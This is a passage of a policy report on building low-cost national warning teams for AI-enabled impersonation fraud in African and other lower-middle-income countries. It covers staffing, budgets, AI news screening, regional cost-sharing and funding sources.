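A country could start with three full-time staff inside an existing body, probably the central bank's fraud desk or the computer security incident response team. They would track only impersonation fraud and note in each case whether they suspect AI was used.

The head of the team should be an experienced fraud investigator who knows whom to call at each bank and has the authority to broadcast warnings without approval. The second person keeps the counts and compares them with the thresholds, which takes only school-level statistics and a spreadsheet. The third answers the hotline and returns calls, and should speak at least two of the main local languages. An AI specialist, perhaps from a university, comes in one day a week to assess recordings and explain new tools. With fewer than three staff, the hotline would close if one person were on holiday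 and another fell ill in the same week.

The team follows a fixed weekly schedule. Every morning someone reads the overnight reports and a filtered list of news. On Monday the analyst updates the counts and marks any that have crossed a threshold. On Tuesday and Wednesday the team calls people back and asks the operators about similar cases. On Thursday it holds a 20-minute call with its contacts at the banks and mobile companies, then spends an hour on the main developers' safety announcements. On Friday it publishes a one-page bulletin and fills in the log. If the third person spends 30 hours a week on checks that take half an hour each, the team can check about 260 signals a month. If 7 per cent of them are real, as in Vietnam, that would be about 18 a month.

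A team can start with a free-call number, a messaging account, a shared spreadsheet with restricted access and a subscription to an AI model for transcribing and sorting reports, and add a dashboard later.

Before it starts work, the team needs a short written agreement with each large mobile operator, the banks' association and the police. Each agreement should name one contact who will answer within a working day. It should commit the organisation to sending monthly counts in agreed categories, without customers' names, and let the team publish totals that don't identify any company. It should also state what the team will do if the counts don't arrive.

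After a month, the team would have a tested contact list and the short reporting form. It should have broadcast its first warning by the third month and run a drill by the sixth. After a year, it can reset its thresholds and publish how many of its warnings were right.

### An estimated yearly budget

The figures below are estimates for a lower-middle-income country of about 20 million people. They assume a wage of $10 an hour, or $20,000 a year, as in the chatbot test. This is generous, since it is more than four times $4,515, the average income that Okolo gives as the top of the lower-middle-income band in 2024. The price of the free-call number comes from the Congolese Ebola system, and the price of the server connection comes from *Case study of Argus in Togo*, which describes a text-message system for clinics.

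| Item | Working | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Three full-time staff | 3 × 2,000 hours × $10 | $60,000 |
| AI specialist | 50 days × $200 | $10,000 |
| Speakers of other languages | 500 hours × $10 | $5,000 |
| On-call pay for nights and weekends | 52 weeks × $100 | $5,200 |
| Free-call number | Price paid in Congo | $15,200 |
| Server connection | 12 months × $168 | $2,000 |
| AI model fees | 500 items a day × 1,000 tokens, at $10 per million | $1,800 |
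| Laptops and phones | $3,000 spread over three years | $1,000 |
| Radio and text warnings | 10 × $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Training, travel and drills | Rough allowance | $6,000 |
| Outside audit | 12 days × $80 | $1,000 |
| Reserve | 10 per cent | $12,700 |
| **Total** | | **About $140,000** |

This comes to less than one cent per person, and server and AI fees make up under 3 per cent of the total. A country whose fraud desk already has two investigators, a hotline and a duty rota could add the rest for about $70,000.

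Whether the capacity pays for itself depends on how many warnings are right. The ten warnings in the earlier example, a quarter of them real, would save listeners $100,000 a year, which covers the $70,000 addition but not a new $140,000 team. If the analyst's checks raised the share of real warnings to three-quarters, the savings would be $300,000 a year, enough to cover either.

### Letting software do the reading

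A team of three can't read every newspaper and public post, so it will want AI to screen them first. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) describes one such tool, built by its Egypt office, in *From Early Warning to Early Action in Egypt* (2025). In late 2023 the office's projects were missing their targets because of inflation and sudden policy changes that nobody had been tracking. A five-person team (two economists, a data scientist, a mathematician and a software developer) adapted a "horizon scanner" that UNDP colleagues had built in Sudan.

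The tool reads social media, national statistics and selected public sources, flags economic figures that fall outside their usual range, and shows staff an "emerging issue of the month". The team wrote a glossary so that the software would recognise the same idea in English and Arabic, and the office's evaluation staff decided how much weight to give each source. Sudan's version had also used radio and song lyrics, but the Egyptian team did not consider these credible. The first full test looked at the arrival of large numbers of Sudanese refugees and migrants. The team added 200 survey interviews because there was so little existing data.

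UNDP reports that the scanner saves a lot of research time, but gives no figures for its cost, its false alarms or what it missed. The scanner helps an aid office plan projects, which is easier than warning the public because planners have weeks to notice a mistake. Some colleagues feared that it would replace them, and the developers spent a lot of time persuading them otherwise. Hotline workers might have the same fear, and they are best placed to notice the software's errors.

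Those errors will be more common in local languages. *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) notes that language models produce more false claims in African languages than in English. Translating everything into English first may not solve this. In a 2025 exercise covering ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu, safety institutes and agencies from Kenya, Singapore and elsewhere found automatic translation of test questions inadequate.

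As a simple monthly check, a native speaker of each language can read 100 randomly chosen items that the software rejected. If 3 per cent of the rejected items were relevant, the chance of finding none among 100 would be about 5 per cent (0.97¹⁰⁰). Finding none therefore suggests that the true share is below 3 per cent. If the software rejects 5,000 Bemba items a month, it could still be missing nearly 150 relevant ones. The check takes under two hours per language and will show whether the software works very poorly in Bemba, but not whether it works slightly worse in Bemba than in other languages.

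### When to grow

The second stage would be a national system for several threats, with about eight staff and a full-time AI specialist. It would require monthly reports from every bank and operator, and add random checks on automated benefit decisions, regular tests of chatbots in local languages and a tip line before elections. At the same wages, with the specialist on double pay, staff would cost $200,000. Visiting 200 families a month at $25 a visit would add $60,000 a year, and the tests, extra warnings and overheads might bring the total to about $400,000.

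The move would be justified if, for three months in a row, the first team had more credible signals than it could check, and if banks or broadcasters acted on at least half of its warnings within the agreed time. If they didn't, more staff would only produce more unused warnings, and the government should first fix whatever stops people from acting. A ministry that buys software to screen benefit claims has a separate reason to add the random checks immediately.

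In the third stage, neighbouring countries would share the expensive work, such as analysing recordings, building language tests and covering night shifts. This makes sense once at least two neighbours have teams that can answer the phone and many of the scams in the log, perhaps a quarter, have appeared in a neighbouring country first. A small country could go straight from the first stage to the third.

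### Sharing the cost with neighbours

The saving from a shared centre follows from a simple formula. If F is the yearly cost of the shared work, v is what each country spends at home and n is the number of countries, then each pays:

cost per country = F ÷ n + v

Suppose the shared work costs $300,000 and each country also spends $140,000 on its own team. A country doing everything alone would pay $440,000. If members split the shared work equally, each would pay $190,000 with six members and $165,000 with twelve. Most of the saving comes from the first few members, and a country's total cannot fall below the $140,000 for its own team.

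Each extra member also adds meetings, translation and negotiation. If this work costs each country $3,000 a year for every other member, the formula gains a term of roughly $3,000 × n. The cost per country is then lowest with 10 members (the square root of 300,000 ÷ 3,000), at about $200,000. A centre for all 54 African countries would cost each of them more than $300,000. The figures are invented, but on these assumptions a group of five to ten neighbours seems a better start than a whole continent.

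In April 2025 Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 African countries, launched an Africa AI Council, mainly to develop the AI industry. Wiaterek and colleagues want the Council to gather existing experts into a working group at once and then set up a permanent task force on AI safety and security. The task force would evaluate models and study local risks while governments build their own teams, and then become a forum for exchanging knowledge. The researchers argue that national plans are too slow, taking one to two years or more, and that a joint representative could get risk information from foreign institutes that no country would otherwise receive.

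The second argument is stronger, since sending one person to an international meeting costs little. The claim about speed is doubtful, because Sierra Leone took six months to build a system it had planned to build in two, during an emergency and within one country. The researchers also don't estimate what the task force would cost.

Most of the pooling that already works is narrower in scope. Ghana's field epidemiology programme has produced 192 graduates, 28 per cent of them from other countries, including Liberia, The Gambia and Sierra Leone (*Needs assessment of the advanced Ghana field epidemiology and laboratory training program*). Sierra Leone's health ministry uses a media-scanning platform that the WHO runs for many countries, according to Resolve to Save Lives' *How event-based surveillance is saving lives in Sierra Leone*. Neither arrangement requires a government to hand over sensitive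 records.

Countries and companies would need to trust a shared warning centre for AI threats with sensitive information. An operator may not want a rival in the next country to learn how criminals got past its identity checks, and a government may not want its neighbours to read reports of ethnic tension. Each country should therefore decide what it sends, and the centre should remove company names.

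Countries save less by sharing costs when they speak different languages. Kenya and Tanzania can split the cost of a Kiswahili test, but a test in a language that only one member speaks counts toward v, however many countries join. Members should be chosen partly for the languages they share.

Data laws can make sharing data expensive. Dias describes how AICE Africa, a research organisation based in Kenya, had to use a costly method of training software without moving the data, because Kenyan law and rules elsewhere in the region restrict transfers. Anonymising the data might have protected people equally well for much less money. A warning centre can avoid most of this problem by exchanging counts and the wording of scams, neither of which identifies a victim.

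Free-riding is the hardest problem, because a public warning helps countries that didn't pay for it. If four of ten members stopped paying, the others' shares would rise from $30,000 to $50,000 each, and more might then leave. Withholding warnings from those four would be a mistake, since a scam that succeeds in one country soon reaches others. The centre could reserve its other services, such as analysing a recording within a few hours, for paying members. Setting fees in proportion to national income would also make it easier for Malawi to stay.

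### What happened to FEWS NET in 2025

Relying on one outside funder can leave a country worse off than paying the full cost itself. FEWS NET, the American-funded network that warned of Somalia's famine, went offline in January 2025 when the United States froze foreign aid. It had covered about 30 countries and forecast hunger several months ahead. Its website closed too, so aid agencies lost easy access to decades of old reports and data as well as the new forecasts.

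Other systems filled part of the gap. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, a UN-backed partnership that grades hunger, kept working, as did the monitoring units of the World Food Programme and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. But the partnership's analysts had relied on FEWS NET for some of their evidence. The partnership also usually reaches its findings together with national governments, whereas FEWS NET could publish a forecast that a government disliked. FEWS NET's website and forecasts returned in the middle of 2025, after about five months.

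An advanced hacking ability takes about five months to reach open-weight models. A team that closed for that long could miss the whole period in which a warning would have been useful, and nobody could recover the fraud reports it failed to collect.

Sierra Leone and Vietnam show why the source of the money matters from the start. Foreign agencies supported the community systems in both countries. Sierra Leone's closed in 2019, which Mergenthaler and colleagues attribute to limited government ownership and competing demands for money. In March 2018, Vietnam's vice-minister of health ordered every province to adopt the method. Clara and colleagues expected the order to let provinces request money for it in their own budgets.

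A warning team can protect itself cheaply. A reserve of $30,000 would pay its three staff for six months, and a university in another country could hold an up-to-date copy of its published data.

### Who should pay

| Source | Advantage | Risk | Best used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| State budget | Can continue for decades | A minister can cut it after an embarrassing finding | Wages |
| Fee on banks and mobile operators | Steady, and paid by firms that gain when fraud falls | Firms may want a say in the warnings, or pass the fee on to customers | Wages and public warnings |
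| AI companies | Free use of models, and technical help | The team also has to judge their products | Model fees, without conditions |
| Foundations and foreign aid | Quick, and willing to pay for something new | Ends with the grant or a change of government abroad | Setting up, language tests |

A small fee on mobile-money operators looks like the best main source of funding. Spread over 10 million users, the $140,000 annual budget comes to 1.4 cents per user, so few customers would notice even if operators passed on the full amount. The law should fix the amount for several years at a time and require that it be paid directly to the team, so that neither the operators nor the finance ministry can reduce it in response to a particular warning.

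AI companies have far more money than the system needs. Dias cites Google's investment of $1 billion in Africa's digital economy over five years, some of which paid for training. But a team that depends on Google for wages would find it hard to announce that Google's assistant gives dangerous medical advice in Bemba. Free model access is safer to accept, because the team could afford the $1,800 a year if the company withdrew the offer.

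Dias also lists development banks and a planned UN Global Fund for AI, which would help every country reach a minimum level of skills, computing power and data. Dias recommends that the fund also pay for assurance. Such a fund would be better suited to paying for the shared centre than for the national team, because F is the part of the cost that no single government has much reason to pay.
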